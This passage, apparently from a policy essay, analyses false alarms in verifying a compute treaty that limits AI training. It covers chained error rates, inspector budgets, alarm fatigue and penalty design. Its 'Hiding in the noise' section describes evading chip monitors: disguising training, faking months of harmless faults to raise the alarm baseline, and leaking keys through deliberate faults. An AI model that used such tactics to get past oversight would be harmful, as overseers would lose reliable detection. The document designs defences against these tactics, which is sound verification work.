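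A request for access is still far from proof of a violation. If the fleet has one violation every ten years, only about one request in 39 will concern a real one. Suppose inspectors then recognise 90% of real violations and mistake permitted work for a violation on 1% of visits. A false allegation will occur only about once every 37 years, but nearly three in ten allegations will be false because true ones are also rare. The accused state should therefore have a chance to answer an allegation before the treaty's council imposes a penalty.

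### When the steps share a mistake

The calculation above multiplies the three steps' error rates, which is valid only if their errors are independent. By that calculation, the steps together let through one false flag in 40,000. If one more false flag in 40,000 has a cause that misleads all three steps, the number of false requests doubles.

| False flags whose cause misleads every step | False requests for access a year |
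|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 112 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,100 |

A bad reference could easily do this. When Kimpson left the reading of users' prompts out of his monitor's reference, the monitor flagged every window of that work. Retesting with the same reference would have flagged it all again, and engineers who judged the case by that reference would have reached the same conclusion.

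Repeating the same reading is also a poor test of disguised work. If a monitor catches disguised training only one time in ten, a second reading will wrongly clear nine out of ten correct flags. For 90% of correct flags to survive the retest, as in the example, the retest must use a stronger method, such as exact re-computation.

The operator has more influence over the explanation step than over the other two. If a good cover story leaves only a 50% chance that a violation is still under suspicion after that step, the chance that it is still under suspicion after all three falls from 73% to 41%. The verifier should ask for records made before the alarm, because an operator can write a convincing repair log afterwards.

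A proposal for checking satellites is a good example of a second look that uses different evidence. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, Huber (2026) simulates spacecraft that search a large constellation for hidden nuclear warheads. The inspecting craft fires high-energy photons at a satellite and counts the neutrons that come back. Huber sets the threshold for a 90% chance of detecting a warhead and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. That rate gives about eight false positives among the 7,852 Starlink satellites in his study, and he allows for about ten.

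A craft flying alongside would then inspect each suspicious satellite again, this time for gamma rays. A warhead would keep emitting them for about a thousandth of a second as fissions set off further fissions, whereas in the simulation a lump of depleted uranium practically stops after a hundredth of that time. The second inspection has to be done from 0.55 km away instead of up to 1.8 km, or with a larger radiation dose. Huber therefore lists rules for these secondary inspections among the minimum contents of a treaty.

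The comparison makes chip monitoring look better than it is, because Huber's inspectors would take 7,852 main readings in five years, while the example fleet could produce five billion a day. Huber also chose his false-positive rate in a simulation, and nobody has measured one in orbit.

### An alarm budget

Huber checked that his inspectors could handle the extra visits. A chip verifier can instead start with the number of investigations it can carry out and calculate how many flags it can allow.

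IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). Suppose a compute treaty also has 14,000 inspector-days a year and sets aside half for routine and random visits. If it covers 20 sites the size of the example fleet, that leaves 350 inspector-days a year to investigate alarms at each site.

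Suppose checking an explanation takes half an inspector-day, a joint review takes ten and a visit takes 50. On the earlier clearance rates, each daily false flag then leads to the following work over a year:

3.65 explanations × 0.5 + 0.18 reviews × 10 + 0.009 visits × 50 ≈ 4.1 inspector-days.

The budget therefore allows 350/4.1, or about 85 false flags a day at each site, instead of 300. To meet it, the verifier would have to reduce the false-positive rate from one in 1,000 chips a day to about one in 3,500. If violating chips score three standard deviations higher than compliant ones on average, the stricter threshold flags about 330 of 1,000 violating chips a day instead of 460, a modest loss for a violation of that size.

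The limit on visits could matter more than the limit on staff. At 300 flags a day, each site produces 2.7 false requests for access a year, so a country with eight such sites would receive about 22, more than the 20 challenge inspections a year in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would need a separate allowance for visits that follow an alarm, or false alarms could use up the inspections meant for hidden sites.

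Repeated faults can also harm the operator. Cankaya points out that a verifier's device inside the data centre could leak information about the secret data it is checking through deliberate failures, at one bit per failure. He wants the parties to agree on a fault rate above which they become suspicious. At 55 faults a year, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take almost five years.

Random visits need no alarm, and they don't imply an accusation because inspectors choose the sites by lot. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how many visits the United States would need to find secret clusters of 16 H100s. Such a cluster draws about 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 households, so it would stand out if it had its own electricity meter. But its owner could hide it behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much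 power. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide one.

| Secret training run | Hidden 16-chip clusters needed | Random visits a year for a 95% chance of finding one within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 131 | 2,600 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,313 | 270 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more hiding places. Parshall compares the figures in the table with the roughly 30,000 inspections a year by OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency. But the draft treaty bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of his smallest case. On his assumptions about chip speed, such a run would need only about two clusters, and finding one would take around 90,000 visits a year. The table also assumes that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right building. If they find them only half the time, the 10<sup>26</sup>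 run requires about twice as many visits.

Power data can narrow the search, since few businesses use electricity as steadily as an AI cluster. In one sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW, six were that steady. If the same share held among the 943,000 commercial buildings that average more than 25 kW, about 7,000 would need a closer look. Parshall reports that Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with unusually high use to help them find cannabis growers, and that this led to a lawsuit. Asking the customers for an explanation would have been a gentler next step.

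### Crying wolf

Even an inspectorate with enough staff may stop taking alarms seriously. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students with alarms during a demanding task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to a share of alarms that roughly matched the share that were true. The rest tended to respond to all of them or none.

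The effect may also lead to deaths outside the laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes and found 12–29% more deaths when an area's share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. The study was observational, but it controlled for other differences between the tornadoes.

Frequent false alarms do not always lead people to ignore true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings of possible mid-air conflicts, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly.

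A chip inspector is probably more like the students than like air traffic controllers, who can see the aircraft on their screens and judge the danger for themselves, because the inspector can't see what a chip is computing. The inspector's alarms would also be far less reliable than the students' alarms. If there were one violation every ten years, only about one in 12,000 of the alarms that reached the operator's explanation would be real, and one in 680 of those that reached the joint review. Staff who responded in proportion to how often alarms were real would ignore nearly all of them, as the operators at THORP did.

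One remedy is to plant test cases. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans so that screeners regularly have something to find. If the two governments secretly added six staged violations a year to the 55 false cases at the joint review, prohibited work would be the correct finding in about one case in ten. The engineers would stay in practice, and the governments would learn how often the engineers wrongly clear a violation. The staged cases would need a permanent label that senior officials, but not the engineers, could see.

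### Hiding in the noise

A cheat could exploit this tendency by keeping violations small and blaming each alarm on a malfunction. Cankaya discusses this danger as the attribution problem.

Critics of his draft think the problem is worse than he suggests. They object mainly to "inspector agents", AI programs that would read a sample of the operator's work and judge whether its purpose was forbidden. They argue that these programs would raise many false alarms, so a cheat could wait until the verifier had learned to dismiss them instead of trying to avoid the random checks. The critics add that the monitor's false-positive rate limits what any investigation can conclude, whoever runs it, so the problem can't be treated as only a political question to settle later.

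The objection is strong for judgements about purpose and for telemetry, where permitted work often looks suspicious. It is weaker for exact re-computation of inference, where mismatches should be very rare if the operator is honest. One critic accepted that inference can be repeated exactly at a reasonable cost but doubted that training can, because each step depends on the last and sampling is harder. A treaty could therefore use re-computation, wherever possible, to settle cases raised by less exact methods.

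The verifier can also keep a running total of alarms, including those it has closed. Suppose an operator disguises its training so well that the monitor flags each chip on only one day in ten, and that a stronger retest confirms 90% of those flags. The operator could then use about 33 chips without adding more than three alarms a day to the usual three. Those chips would need almost a year to pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but the extra alarms would push the running total five standard deviations above its expected value in about nine days.

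This works only if three a day is the true normal rate. Before cheating, an operator could cause harmless faults for months until six alarms a day seemed normal. The verifier should compare alarms with the rate measured before the treaty began, not with the site's recent average.

A cap on open cases would discourage stalling. If three alarms arrive each day and each takes a day to resolve, about three cases are open on average. With a cap of ten, a compliant site would exceed it on about one day in 3,400, or once in nine years. If the operator took four days to answer each alarm, 12 cases would be open on average, and the site would exceed the cap on two days out of three. Exceeding the cap should lead to more re-computation and more staff, not an accusation.

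Some innocent faults will never be explained, like the chip defects that Google's suppliers could not reproduce. The verifier should count these cases in a separate category, because it would be unfair to treat them as violations and unwise to record them as solved. A compliant site that averages 2.7 unexplained cases a year would have eight or more in one year only about once in 140 years. But if an operator cheats once and then stops, the count may rise by only one case, which would be very weak evidence of cheating.

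### Penalties that can be undone

Some cases will remain uncertain even after every step, and the parties must still choose a response that neither excuses every supposed malfunction nor severely punishes the innocent.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in cartels. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) consider firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price may fall because a firm cheated or because demand was weak. In their model, when the price falls below an agreed trigger, all the firms stop restricting output for a fixed period and then resume cooperating.

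The firms never cheat in this equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war. Each firm knows that the others complied but punishes them anyway, because cheating would be profitable without the threat of punishment. When nobody can investigate the cause of an alarm, false alarms therefore inevitably harm firms that complied, and the best the firms can do is keep the punishment as short as deterrence allows.

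A simplified version shows how long a treaty suspension would have to be. Let a month of mutual compliance be worth one unit more to each side than a month without the treaty, and let a month of cheating bring an extra gain of *g*. Cheating triggers a suspension with probability D a month and compliance triggers one with probability F. If both sides value the future as much as the present, a suspension of T months deters cheating when

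(D − F) × T / (1 + F × T) ≥ *g*.

The denominator is there because frequent suspensions make the treaty worth less, so a further suspension is less of a threat. The table sets D at 50% and *g* at two months' worth of compliance.

| Monthly chance of a false trigger | Shortest suspension that deters cheating | Share of time suspended, though nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 0% |
| 1% | 5 months | 5% |
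| 5% | 6 months | 23% |
| 10% | 10 months | 50% |
| 15% | 40 months | 86% |
| 17% or more | None is long enough | – |

Ending the treaty permanently after a trigger would be a worse rule than suspending it for six months. With a 5% monthly chance of a false trigger, the treaty would end after 20 months on average, even if everyone were obeying it. Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, a verifier can investigate, and each step that lowers F allows a shorter suspension.

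A full suspension is also a blunt penalty, because it frees both sides to train whatever they like. For an unexplained case, the treaty could instead require more frequent re-computation, replacement of the suspect chips or a temporary reduction in the operator's approved training. The parties can reverse all of these if the cause turns out to be innocent, unlike a military strike on a data centre, which the draft by Scher and colleagues permits as a last resort.

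Retaliation can also outlast the mistake that began it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat. Suppose both play tit for tat, a strategy of copying the other player's last move. If one mistakes cooperation for cheating and retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and the exchange continues until another mistake ends it.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) used computer tournaments to compare ways of handling accidental wrong moves. A generous player lets some of the other side's apparent cheating pass. If both players let one instance in three pass, a mistaken accusation leads to two retaliations on average. A contrite player who has cheated by accident accepts the other side's retaliation without hitting back. Generosity did very well against players who had not adapted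 to accidents. Against players who had adapted, contrition restored cooperation even faster than generosity and was harder to exploit.

Contrition works when the operator has made a mistake, such as failing to record a software update. The operator can admit the error, pay for the extra checks and refrain from retaliating against the other country's data centres. This approach is less effective after a false alarm, because the operator knows it did nothing wrong and may see the extra checks as an unprovoked attack. The treaty can reduce this danger by letting both sides see the same evidence and stating in advance that extra checks after an unexplained alarm are not a finding of guilt.
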